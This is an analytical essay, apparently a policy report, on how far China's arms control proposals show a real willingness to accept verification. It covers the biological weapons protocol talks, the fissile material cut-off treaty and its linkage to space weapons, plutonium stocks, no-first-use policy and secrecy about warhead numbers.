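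Inspectors could also look for radioactive gas and fresh excavation. The treaty would let them search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, no more than 50 kilometers across. The two locations Floyd published for June 2020 are too far apart to fit inside one search area, so whoever requested an inspection would first have to choose one or narrow the location. The CTBTO planned a full inspection rehearsal in Namibia for 2026, but it cannot send a team to Lop Nur or anywhere else until the nine missing countries ratify.

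## China's call for biological weapons verification

Unlike the test ban treaty, which is not in force but has a monitoring network, the Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking compliance, although it has been in force since March 1975. Its members, which have included China since 1984, promise not to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States each have a veto.

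China says it wants a binding protocol that would add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, and its State Council Information Office also supports a dedicated international agency for biological arms control. Negotiators had nearly finished such a protocol in 2001 when the United States rejected it. During those talks, China had to say which checks it would accept, and it resisted some of the strongest.

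### Why biology is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors look for missing kilograms of material, but that doesn't work with bacteria, because they multiply. A laboratory could destroy its stock before inspectors arrived and regrow it later from a vial in a freezer. Satellites are not much help because the work needs little space. The equipment is also ordinary, since a fermenter that produces vaccines can produce weapons too.

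Wilson (1999) reports in *Strengthening the BWC* that negotiators in Geneva did not think governments could declare every site with such equipment. Western governments also warned against treating airlocks and filtered air as signs of a weapons program, since earlier programs had worked without formal containment. Defensive research is even harder to judge. The convention lets scientists grow dangerous germs to test vaccines, so inspectors would have to work out what the scientists intended. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program while it was a member of the convention.

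### The draft protocol

In 1994 the convention's members gave a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, the task of drafting measures to strengthen it. By early 2001 the group's draft contained around 1,400 brackets marking disputed wording. On 30 March its chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, offered a 210-page compromise. Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, describes how it would have worked:

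- Declarations. Governments would report on past weapons programs and on relevant work, including biodefense.
- Visits. A new international organization would send staff to declared sites chosen at random. It could also seek a clarification visit if a declaration looked wrong or incomplete.
- Investigations. Inspectors could go to a suspect facility, or to an area where someone might have used a biological weapon.

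The random visits were fairly mild. The host would decide how much the visitors saw, and their report could not mention any refusal of access. Clarification visits could become compulsory, but only slowly. The suspected government would have 30 days to answer in writing, and if the answer didn't settle the matter, meetings would follow. The head of the organization could then suggest that the government invite a visit. If the government did not do so within 21 days, the Executive Council could order one, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus.

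### What China asked for

Several Chinese demands would have put more of the burden on other countries. China reportedly wanted governments to declare ordinary production plants only if they operated at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of containment. Most level 3 sites were in the West. According to Wilson, China accepted that most declarations would come from Western countries and argued that the greatest risk of cheating was there too. Western governments replied that some of their factories used level 3 containment only to satisfy safety laws. China also wanted countries to account for weapons programs going back to June 1925, which would have covered Japan's wartime program, while Tóth's text went back only to 1946.

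China was among the countries more reluctant to accept visits. In January 1999 it submitted a paper titled *Clarification procedures and voluntary visit* (1999). That September, the caucus of mostly developing countries to which it belonged proposed a package that included fairly strong random visits. China reportedly didn't agree to all of it, though Wilson doesn't say which parts it opposed. If a country suspected that another had failed to declare a site, China and Iran wanted the two governments to consult, while the European Union wanted compulsory visits to be possible. This was a serious weakness in China's position, because a government would most likely hide a weapons program at an undeclared site.

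The United States was no more willing to accept random visits. The Acronym Institute reported in 1999 that Washington opposed all visits except voluntary ones, a position close to the American drug industry's. Wilson heard that American officials wanted a united Western front partly because being isolated would reveal how close many of their positions were to China's and India's.

China also objected to how the Executive Council would decide on investigations. Many Western governments wanted a "red light" rule, under which an investigation goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, as with challenge inspections for chemical weapons. Many developing countries wanted a "green light" rule, which requires a vote in favor. Tóth used the red light rule when a country alleged a biological weapons attack on its own territory, and the green light rule for investigations of facilities. Rissanen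 records that China was unhappy with this mixture, but not what it wanted instead. Given its stance in the test ban talks, it probably wanted to make investigations harder to start.

China, India, Iran and Pakistan also worried that inspectors studying a suspicious outbreak might use the investigation to enter a sensitive facility nearby. Negotiators had in mind the 1979 anthrax outbreak near a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Investigators of an outbreak like that would miss the most important evidence if they could not enter the laboratory.

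China was far more ambitious about trade. The Australia Group, an informal body of thirty mostly Western countries, coordinated controls on chemical and biological exports and shared information about refused sales. China considered the group discriminatory and wanted it abolished. In its place, China proposed a common control list, certificates naming the end user, declarations of transfers, free trade among the protocol's members and a way to settle disputes over refused sales. China's ambassador, Hu Xiaodi, said that countries could keep national export laws but would have to abolish or amend any controls incompatible with the protocol.

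Western governments answered that joining a treaty does not prove a country is complying with it. Italy asked whether supporters of an appeals system would let an international body overrule their own refusals to sell dangerous items. Ward (2004), a critic of the protocol talks, argues that the Non-Aligned Movement, which he describes as developing countries and China, used the subject of scientific cooperation to pursue a development agenda that had little to do with weapons. But these demands also matched China's long-standing complaint about supplier clubs, and declaring transfers would have given the organization useful information.

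Finally, China insisted that the protocol take effect only after more than half of the convention's members had ratified it, including the three depositaries, Britain, Russia and the United States. With 143 members at the time, that meant at least 72 ratifications. Tóth proposed requiring 65, with a regional balance, so that no single country could block the protocol. China's formula would have given the United States a veto, and China would never have had to open its laboratories under the protocol unless the United States did too.

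Judging by these talks, China backed a weak version of on-site verification. It would have accepted declarations and some visits, but it wanted to limit the checks most likely to expose a hidden program. These were opening demands, though, and China might have softened them, as it had near the end of the test ban talks.

### The American rejection

The United States said very little in the spring of 2001, while the new Bush administration reviewed its policy. When the talks resumed in late July, more than 50 of the 55 or so participating countries spoke in favor of finishing the protocol on the basis of Tóth's text, according to Graham Pearson in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). China said it believed "more than ever" in a successful conclusion and called for compromise.

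On 25 July the United States rejected the protocol text, saying it could not support the text "even with changes". It argued that methods that had worked for other weapons would not work for biological ones, and that the protocol would endanger national security and commercial secrets. Australia, an American ally, disagreed, pointing out that the text let hosts protect such information.

The negotiators then tried to write a report on what had happened. The United States would not accept one that blamed it, even if the text called it only "one delegation". The negotiators agreed on several paragraphs, but the talks ended in the early hours of 18 August without even a one-paragraph report. Pearson, Dando and Sims called the US decision to reject the protocol a "huge mistake" in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. At a conference of the convention's members later that year, China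 called the American position "neither fair nor reasonable", according to the Acronym Institute.

China's complaint was justified, because the United States had spent years negotiating a protocol and then refused to discuss changes to it. But the American decision also spared China the difficult choice of whether to sign a text that kept the Australia Group and allowed compulsory visits, so it is unknown whether Beijing would have signed.

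### Calling for a protocol since 2001

China and many developing countries have kept asking for a binding protocol. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the United States said in 2021 that it would oppose any new call that ignored the problems of 2001, some of which might have become worse.

The members agreed in 2022 to set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven subjects. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a plan for a special conference in 2025 failed because of Russia. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) leaves the 1994 negotiating mandate in place, so members could in principle return to the protocol talks.

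By the end of its August 2026 session, the group had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text of its report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) says that Iran and Russia had objected at recent sessions, and that the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. Most of the agreed verification text concerns what a future working group would discuss, and none of it provides for inspections. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) found that export controls were still among the hardest issues, as they had been in 2001. The group's last session was due to open on 7 December 2026, and a conference of all members will consider its report in 2027.

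CBW Events doesn't list China among the main objectors. The point China did press in August was about the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, principles that Chinese and foreign researchers wrote in 2021 for scientists' codes of conduct. The United States proposed deleting the reference to them, and Iran wanted only to "take note" of them. China said that it had already accepted "acknowledge" instead of "endorse" and would not weaken the wording further. The guidelines are voluntary and involve no inspections.

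A simple calculation shows why the call for a protocol says little about China's willingness to accept one. Suppose a government privately dislikes the idea of inspections. Calling for them earns it diplomatic credit *D*, but living under them would cost it *C*. If the chance that another country blocks the protocol is *p*, the government gains from making the call whenever

*D* > (1 − *p*)*C*

With the made-up values *D* = 5 and *C* = 50, the call benefits the government whenever the chance of a veto is above 90 percent. At 95 percent the expected loss is 2.5, but at 80 percent it is 10, and the government would do better to keep quiet. While an American veto is nearly certain, sincere and insincere governments can both call for a protocol, and outsiders can't tell them apart. China's detailed demands in 1999 and early 2001 are better evidence, because a protocol that would bind China was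 still a real possibility then.

If American opposition weakened, China's call for verification would be better evidence of whether it is willing to cooperate. In September 2025 President Trump offered to lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. CBW Events (2025) doubted that countries would trust such a system if they couldn't see how it reached its conclusions. An American proposal that included inspections would be a better test of China, which would have to accept it, reject it or bargain over the details.

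### Covid-19 as a test of openness

The Covid-19 pandemic raised the problem that had worried China in 1999, an outbreak close to a sensitive laboratory. The first known cases were in Wuhan, where a research institute studies bat coronaviruses. An international team convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) spent about four weeks in China in early 2021, working with Chinese scientists who had collected most of the data. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said afterwards that the team had trouble getting raw data. That July he proposed a second phase of the investigation that included audits of Wuhan laboratories, and China refused.

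In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said that China still had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early COVID-19 patients, or information it had requested about the work and safety conditions at Wuhan laboratories. China's State Council Information Office says that China has shared information about infectious diseases, including the complete genome of the virus. China did share the genome, which let other countries begin designing tests and vaccines, but that doesn't answer the questions about the laboratories.

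China's refusal to let the WHO into the laboratories counts against its call for biological verification, even though the WHO was not conducting a weapons inspection. The stakes were high, other countries had an obvious interest in the answer, and a protocol would probably cover laboratories of that kind. The WHO had no legal power to demand entry, so China broke no inspection agreement by refusing. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, and a government without a weapons program might still hide records out of embarrassment about a laboratory accident or a slow response. Chinese experts also tend to distinguish between treaty inspections and openness that outsiders demand.

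### Accusations in both directions

The US State Department has said in its compliance reports that Chinese military medical institutions do research with possible weapons uses. The department also says it can't tell whether China eliminated a biological weapons program that Washington believes it once had. NTI's *China Biological Overview* names two facilities with possible links to an offensive program: a military microbiology institute in Beijing and a vaccine producer in Lanzhou. China describes the Beijing institute as a biodefense facility and says the country has always fully met its obligations under the convention.

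Neither side can settle the argument with public evidence. The United States relies mostly on intelligence and on research that could be defensive, and China has no inspection record for its biological facilities like the one it has for its chemical plants. A verification protocol would have given each government a way to test the other's claims, although inspectors at the Beijing institute might find only the equipment and germs that any biodefense laboratory has.

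China has supported an investigation when the United States was the target. In November 2022, Russia asked the Security Council to investigate its claims about American-funded biological laboratories in Ukraine. China was the only other member to vote in favor. SIPRI reports that the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten remaining members abstained in protest at Russia's conduct. China could argue that the request followed the convention's complaint procedure. But it had refused laboratory audits in Wuhan the year before, and the American veto was as predictable as American opposition to a verification protocol, so China risked very little by voting for the investigation.

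## The fissile material treaty and weapons in space

China said it supported a ban on producing nuclear explosive material, but it helped block the negotiations. From 1999 to 2003 it would not let them begin unless governments also took up the issue of weapons in space. On biological weapons, by contrast, China could call for inspections after 2001 knowing that the United States would probably block them.

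### A ban on new bomb material

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A country enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges. It makes plutonium by irradiating uranium in a reactor, then dissolves the used fuel to extract it, a step called reprocessing.

The proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty would ban the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons. Governments could still enrich uranium and reprocess fuel for power reactors, so inspectors would have to check that nothing from those plants went into bombs. The NPT requires no such inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states. If China joined, this would be its first treaty limiting the supply of material for its warheads, though it wouldn't limit the number of warheads.

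The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was responsible for negotiating the treaty. It works by consensus, so any one of its members (66 in 2003) can block a decision, including a decision to start negotiating. In 1994 it asked a Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, to find terms that everyone could accept. Shannon (1995) announced in *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* that the members had agreed on a short mandate directing a committee to negotiate a "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable" treaty.

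Some members thought the mandate covered only future production, and others wanted to discuss existing stocks. Shannon's solution was to let any delegation raise the subject once negotiations began. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that even the word "cut-off" is contentious, because it suggests that the treaty would cover only future production. A ban on future production alone would leave Russia and the United States with far more material than any other country, even if it applied equally to everyone.

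### Linkage, 1999 to 2003

On 11 August 1998 the conference finally agreed to negotiate on Shannon's terms. But the year's session was almost over, and the negotiating committee needed fresh approval in 1999, which it never got.

In 1999, President Clinton announced that the United States would again pursue a national missile defense. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *FMCT and Issue Linkage*, China then began actively tying the fissile material talks to talks on an arms race in outer space. The federation thinks China probably wanted to keep the option of making more bomb material.

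The connection between missile defense and fissile material is fairly simple. Suppose a country wants *W* warheads to reach an attacker after absorbing a first strike. If a fraction *s* of its warheads survives the strike and the attacker's defenses stop a fraction *d* of the survivors, it needs

*N* = *W* / [*s*(1 − *d*)]

With the made-up values *W* = 10 and *s* = 0.1, the country needs 100 warheads if there is no defense, 200 if the defense stops half of the incoming warheads and 400 if it stops three quarters. At 5 kilograms of plutonium per warhead, it needs half a ton, one ton or two tons. A government that accepts a production ban before it knows how good the defense will be is betting that its present stock is enough. Russia and the United States have much larger stocks and could easily take that risk.

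This explains why China cared about missile defense, but a treaty on space weapons would have only partly addressed that concern, because a ban on weapons in orbit wouldn't cover interceptors based on land or ships.

China at first insisted that the two negotiations "start together or not at all", as the Arms Control Association put it. Washington wanted to negotiate only on fissile material. China then reduced its demand in two steps:

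- Until June 2002 it wanted a committee to negotiate a treaty on space weapons.
- In June 2002 it said it would accept a committee that worked "with a view to negotiating" a legal instrument.
- In August 2003 it accepted a compromise by five ambassadors, under which the committee's work would include "the possibility of negotiating" one.

Hu Xiaodi, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, said the compromise wording was "still far from meeting China's position", but he accepted it and asked other governments to respond in kind (Hu, 2003).

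The United States didn't, and according to NTI it had said earlier that it would discuss space only if the discussions did not prejudge the outcome. The 2003 session ended in September without a work program, the fifth year in a row without negotiations. Boese, reporting for the Arms Control Association, found no clear explanation of why China's concession had failed to revive the conference. In 2004 the Bush administration made agreement even harder by concluding that it was "not realistically possible to verify the treaty in any meaningful way", which the Acronym Institute described as essentially a rejection of Shannon's mandate.

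The conference agreed on a work program in 2009, after the Obama administration resumed US support for a verifiable treaty. The program provided for negotiations on fissile material but only discussions on space, and China did not block it. Pakistan then kept the conference from carrying out the program and has opposed the treaty ever since. It wants the treaty to cover existing stocks because India has more fissile material. In October 2025 Pakistan told the UN that a ban on production alone would be "cost-free for its proponents".

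China gained very little from linkage. It got a phrase about the possibility of negotiating, in a program that the conference never adopted, and then a place for space on the 2009 agenda, which Pakistan blocked. The United States did not give up missile defense and withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

The effect of linkage on the treaty is harder to judge. Linkage was a main obstacle for about four and a half of the 31 years since Shannon's report, and Washington shares the blame for those years because it refused even the weaker versions of a space mandate. But those years may have been the treaty's best chance, since Pakistan had let the 1998 decision through and the Clinton administration wanted a verifiable treaty. Pakistan could still have changed its mind during the negotiations, as it did in 2009. If the federation is right about China's motive, Beijing gained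 from the delay itself, because it kept the option of making more bomb material without openly opposing the treaty.

### The draft treaty on space weapons

China and Russia also proposed a space treaty, presenting an outline in June 2002, a full draft in 2008 and a revised one in 2014. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The new treaty would ban placing weapons of any kind in space and the use or threat of force against other countries' satellites.

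The draft treaty would not have banned building or testing anti-satellite weapons on the ground. In 2007 China had destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile launched from its own territory, scattering thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. The draft would not clearly have forbidden that test, because the target was China's own satellite. A country that joined the treaty could also have kept such a missile, as long as it promised not to fire it at other countries' satellites.

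The draft also had no verification system, which China and Russia left to a possible later protocol. Verification would be difficult because a satellite that can approach another to repair it can also damage it, and it is hard to distinguish repair from attack with ground telescopes. A government could also legally store finished space weapons on the ground, then launch them in a crisis.

In 2008 and again in 2014, the United States objected to the lack of verification and the omission of ground-based weapons. These objections were sound, but better verification probably wouldn't have won U.S. support. Washington had refused to negotiate on space before there was a draft to criticize, and at one point was the only country blocking such negotiations, according to Boese in *CD Deadlock Continues as U.S. and China Square Off*.

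The draft is therefore weak evidence that China is willing to accept limits. It would have constrained the weapons that worried Beijing most, American interceptors in orbit, but not the kind China had tested. The 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office still presents the draft as the basis for a binding agreement. The white paper calls for an "internationally verifiable" fissile material treaty, but its section on outer space doesn't call for verification.

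### Four moratoriums and one refusal

While the treaty talks are stuck, a government can still announce that it has stopped producing fissile material for weapons. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have done so, but China has not. The figures below are estimates from *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts.

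| Country | Plutonium in weapons or available for them, start of 2025 (metric tons) | Declared production moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 88 | Yes |
| United States | 38.4 | Yes |
| France | 6 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | Yes |
| China | 3 | No |

Russia and the United States give up little by observing a moratorium, since both have more plutonium than they need. China's small stock only partly explains its refusal, because Britain has about as much plutonium and has declared a moratorium anyway. The difference is that China is enlarging its arsenal much faster.

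China has defended its refusal with some determination. Project Ploughshares' *2022 NPT Review Conference fails to deliver* reports that China was ready to block the final document of the 2022 conference to review the NPT if it included a moratorium on producing fissile material. Governments took the passage out. The 2026 review conference also dropped moratorium language from its draft, but the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* doesn't say who wanted it removed. China's proposals for that conference, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), urged all five nuclear-weapon states to keep their moratorium on testing but didn't mention one on production.

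China probably isn't producing bomb material at the moment. Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly disarmament survey (2026) reports this as the general assessment, and the panel doesn't list China among current producers. A moratorium would therefore only commit China to continuing its apparent pause, and nobody could check whether it complied. Beijing still refuses to declare one, which suggests it wants to be free to start producing again.

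China's small plutonium stock gives it a reason to keep open the option of producing more. Three tons is enough for 5 kilograms in each of its roughly 600 warheads. If China had 1,000 warheads, a number the Pentagon expects it to exceed, each would get 3 kilograms, about half of what the Nagasaki bomb contained. Modern designs use less than that bomb did, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Is Russia Helping China Expand Its Nuclear Weapons Program* also concludes from public estimates that China doesn't have enough plutonium for more than 1,000 warheads. Those estimates could be wrong. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, notes that the panel's figure for China stayed at 2.9 tons, give or take 0.6, during years when American and Swedish estimates showed the arsenal growing by 60 to 100 warheads a year.

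### Plutonium from civilian plants

China is building civilian plants that could supply more plutonium if the government wants it. The Pentagon is most concerned about two CFR-600 fast reactors at Xiapu, on the southeast coast. Operators can surround a fast reactor's core with a "blanket" of ordinary uranium, some of which turns into plutonium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* explains that this plutonium is weapon-grade if they remove the blanket early. The Pentagon said in 2025 that the reactors, once running, would restore China's ability to make weapon-grade plutonium.

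The two reactors are further along than the Pentagon thought. In December 2025, it reported that the first was probably still in testing and the second under construction. According to Zhang (2026), a nuclear analyst who follows China's program through satellite images and Chinese sources, the first was connected to the grid in early 2024, and the second likely began trial operation in the fall of 2026.

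Russia's supply terms also give reason to doubt that China built the reactors for weapons. Russia supplies the first reactor's fuel and some of the technology, on the condition that what the reactors produce is not put to military use. Zhang expects that China may later switch to its own fuel, but the condition on Russian technology would presumably still apply. The terms are a legal barrier but don't physically prevent military use. If China broke them, Russia would be the government with the right to complain.

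The other concern is reprocessing. China has built plants at Jinta, in northwestern Gansu province, to extract plutonium from the used fuel of power reactors. In *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant*, Zhang (2026) concludes from steam plumes and other signs that the first plant was running by mid-2025. At full capacity it would separate about 2 tons of plutonium a year, twice what one CFR-600 needs. A second plant of the same size is finished and a third is under construction. Two plants together would separate more plutonium in a year than China holds in its military stock.

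This would be reactor-grade plutonium, which is harder to make into reliable warheads. The more immediate concern is that nobody outside China knows how much there is. Until 2017 China sent the IAEA a yearly figure for its civilian plutonium, and the last one was 40.9 kilograms at the end of 2016. Zhang estimates that China may now have 4 to 5 tons. He argues that resuming the reports would be in China's own interest.

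Beijing complains about Japan's plutonium. In October 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that "a certain non-nuclear-weapon state" was accumulating plutonium with "no credible civilian use", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). Japan does own far more plutonium than China. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) lists 44.4 tons at the end of 2024, of which 8.6 tons were in Japan. But Japan publishes the figure every year, and all of its plutonium is under international safeguards.

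### China's present terms

China's State Council Information Office says in its white paper that China supports a fissile material treaty, subject to several conditions. The Conference on Disarmament, which it calls the "only appropriate forum", must negotiate the treaty on the basis of the Shannon mandate. The conference must first agree on a "comprehensive and balanced program of work", and "all key stakeholders" must take part in the negotiations.

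The demand for balance is a milder form of the old linkage. Hu used almost the same words in 2003 when he argued for simultaneous negotiations on nuclear disarmament, fissile material, space and security assurances. China no longer names space as a condition for starting negotiations, but it could still reject a program that gave space too little weight.

The white paper doesn't name the key stakeholders, though the phrase must include India and Pakistan. China has a fair reason to want them in, because a treaty that stopped Chinese production while India's continued would put China at a disadvantage. But Pakistan refuses to negotiate on the terms available, so under this condition its refusal keeps China out too. The condition also rules out a treaty among willing countries outside the conference. As with the biological weapons protocol, China gives up very little by supporting a treaty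 that another country is blocking.

Other nuclear powers aren't pushing very hard for the treaty either. Russia said in 2025 that the idea had become largely obsolete. Later that year, the UN General Assembly voted to keep the treaty on its agenda, with 166 countries in favor and China, Russia and the United States abstaining.

A moratorium, by contrast, doesn't need Pakistan's consent. France, which chairs the talks among the five nuclear-weapon states, said in April 2026 that it would urge them to discuss one this year. None of the five has said whether they discussed it at their October meeting.

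## No first use, secrecy about numbers and three-way limits

China has rejected a cap on its warheads as firmly as it has rejected a moratorium on producing fissile material for them. Instead, it offers a promise about when it would use nuclear weapons. Cheng, in *China to work with all parties*, reports that on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, the government pledged not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Under this pledge, China would use them only after a nuclear attack, even if it were losing a conventional war.

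China gave up little when it first pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. It had almost no bombs and no missile that could reach the United States, so striking first would have invited destruction for little gain. Now that it has hundreds of warheads and long-range missiles, it gives up more. Without the pledge, for instance, it could threaten early nuclear use to keep American forces out of a war over Taiwan. Beijing has nevertheless kept the pledge in its official policy, most prominently in the 2025 white paper.

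### A treaty the other four didn't want

In the 1990s China offered the other four nuclear-weapon states a draft treaty in which all five would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another, but none accepted it. Chinese officials still bring up the idea, often when Washington asks for limits. Beijing has rejected three-way talks with the United States and Russia since President Trump first proposed them in 2019, and has suggested a no-first-use agreement instead, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026).

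The United States has a reason to reject a no-first-use pledge. It promises to defend allies such as Japan with nuclear weapons if necessary, and the pledge would weaken that guarantee against a conventional attack. This would be a further gain for China, which objects to these guarantees. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Beijing also wants Washington to accept mutual vulnerability, meaning that each country could always retaliate against the other. Clarke (2025), an Australian specialist on Chinese security policy, cites this view in an article on the white paper.

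As with the biological weapons protocol, China can make the proposal confident that others will refuse it. But China has applied this rule to itself for more than sixty years without waiting for anyone else. Even if all five countries signed, inspectors could not check what a leader would decide in a war.

### The force behind the promise

A government planning to strike first would want many warheads ready at short notice, so that it could destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground. Outsiders can check whether China has such a force, and for most of its nuclear history it did not. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, uses an estimate of around 260 warheads in 2015, half a century after China's first test. *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu 2025) summarizes research on why Beijing avoids arms control.

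For decades China also kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. To strike first, soldiers would have had to take warheads out of storage and mount them on missiles, which takes time and might be visible to foreign satellites. This was real restraint, because separate storage made it easier for an enemy to destroy the warheads before China could use them. Beijing may also have had a domestic motive, since central storage keeps warheads out of the hands of local commanders.

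China also held back on missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. Such missiles are useful for a first strike because one can destroy several enemy missiles. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, write that China could have deployed them in the early 1980s but waited until 2014. They think China has still deployed fewer of them than it could, and none in its newest silos.

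Kristensen and Korda compile yearly estimates for SIPRI, the Swedish institute. These are their figures for the five nuclear-weapon states in January 2026:

| Country | Warheads on missiles or at bomber bases | In storage but usable | Retired, awaiting dismantling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 0 | 620 |
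| France | 280 | 10 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 0 | 225 |

About 5 percent of China's usable warheads, an estimated 34, are with its forces, compared with 48 percent of America's and 41 percent of Russia's. The estimate of 34, up from 24 a year earlier, is very uncertain and relies partly on private remarks by American officials that Chinese submarines on patrol may carry nuclear warheads.

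### Silos and early warning

The newer parts of the force are harder to reconcile with the pledge. Commercial satellite images have revealed three new fields of silos for intercontinental missiles, 320 silos in total. The Pentagon said in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but they know of no public evidence that the missiles in the new silos carry nuclear warheads.

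Empty silos can be useful to a country that expects to be attacked. Suppose China has 100 missiles in 320 silos and the United States can't tell which silos are full. To destroy the 100 missiles, the United States would have to attack every silo. At two warheads per silo, that would take 640 warheads, more than a third of those it has deployed. Nobody outside China knows whether this is the plan. If it is, Beijing would have a strong reason to keep inspectors away, because they could show which silos were empty.

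Silos are also easy to find and can't move, which puts pressure on a government to fire its missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. China seems to be preparing to do this. The Pentagon calls this "early warning counterstrike" and says China has at least three satellites that watch for missile launches. According to its 2025 report, they can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars would then probably confirm the warning, giving leaders time to order a launch before the first warhead arrives.

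The Chinese government partly acknowledges this. It says in the white paper that it is improving its "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", which the Arms Control Association reads as addressing the American claim without quite confirming it. The Pentagon says Chinese missile units have also practiced firing quickly and staying on high alert.

Launching on warning is consistent with no first use only if the warning is correct. If a satellite mistook something else for an American missile and the radars failed to catch the error, China would start a nuclear war while believing that it was retaliating. Checking one kind of sensor against another, as Russia and the United States also do, makes this less likely. But an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive. After the four minutes needed for detection, leaders would have less than 26 minutes to confirm the warning,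 decide and launch, and even less if the missile came from a submarine nearby.

Two other Chinese weapons raise doubts about the no-first-use pledge. In 2021 China reportedly tested a system that puts a warhead into low orbit for part of its flight, which shortens the enemy's warning time and may let the warhead avoid missile defenses. The system could help China attack first or get a retaliatory strike past American interceptors. The DF-26, a shorter-range missile, can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, so an enemy might mistake a conventional launch for nuclear first use.

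On this evidence, the pledge is quite credible as a promise not to attempt a disarming strike on the United States. China has far too few warheads to destroy America's 3,700, and it keeps most of its own in storage. The evidence is weaker on limited first use, such as a single strike on a military base in the Pacific, because that would take only a few warheads. There, outsiders have mainly Beijing's word and its long practice of keeping warheads off missiles, a practice that may now be changing.

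### Why China won't publish a number

In April 2026 Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China's report to the NPT review conference had reaffirmed that its nuclear policy is transparent, according to CGTN's *China's nuclear policy injects stability, certainty to the world, says FM spokesperson* (2026). This is transparency about intentions, which Chinese officials prefer to openness about the number of weapons.

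The Chinese government promises to keep its forces at the "minimum level required for national security", but it doesn't say what that level is. The phrase could describe 260 warheads, 620 or 1,000. In the white paper, the government also says that it has never entered an arms race over the size of its nuclear arsenal and never will, but nobody can test that claim properly without figures.

The case for secrecy is that a small nuclear power can deter a first strike partly by hiding how many warheads it has. Suppose a country has 100 warheads and wants at least 10 to survive a surprise attack. If it publishes the total, an enemy that has found 95 of them knows that only five would survive. If it keeps the total secret, the enemy has to worry that there are 150 and that 55 would survive, so it may decide not to attack.

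With *N* warheads, the country can lose a share of up to 1 − 10/*N* and still have its 10. If missile defenses would stop half of whatever it fires back, it needs 20 survivors, and the share falls to 1 − 20/*N*:

| Warheads | Share China could lose, no defenses | Share China could lose if defenses stop half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 percent | 80 percent |
| 260 (estimate for 2015) | 96.2 percent | 92.3 percent |
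| 620 (January 2026) | 98.4 percent | 96.8 percent |
| 1,000 (American forecast for 2030) | 99 percent | 98 percent |

The figure of 10 survivors is arbitrary, but any fixed number gives the same pattern. To let no more than 10 of 620 warheads through, an enemy would have to destroy 600 of them, even if its defenses stopped half of the rest. No general could promise that, even if China had published the total. As the force grows, secrecy about its size protects China less.

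Secrecy about locations still matters, however, because China keeps 586 of its warheads in central and regional storage sites, where one enemy warhead could destroy many at once. The table applies however warheads are lost, and an attack on a few storage sites could bring losses close to the limit. China could reduce that danger by putting more warheads on mobile missiles and submarines, but this would weaken the best physical evidence for its no-first-use pledge.

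So the argument against inspections is stronger than the one against publishing a total. A total doesn't reveal where the warheads are. Inspectors would have to visit the storage sites, and Coe and Vaynman think that kind of exposure prevents many arms control agreements. Britain, whose force is much smaller than China's, stopped publishing its warhead count in 2021 but still announces an upper limit, currently 260. China could announce an upper limit too.

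A government can hardly hide its warhead numbers completely, because foreign analysts can estimate them from its launchers, its bases and the plutonium and enriched uranium it has probably made. Secrecy may mainly make those estimates less reliable. American intelligence predicts that China will have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. Going from 620 to 1,000 in four or five years means adding roughly 75 to 95 a year, but SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 during 2025. Either the buildup will speed up or the prediction is too high, and Beijing could clear up much of the doubt.

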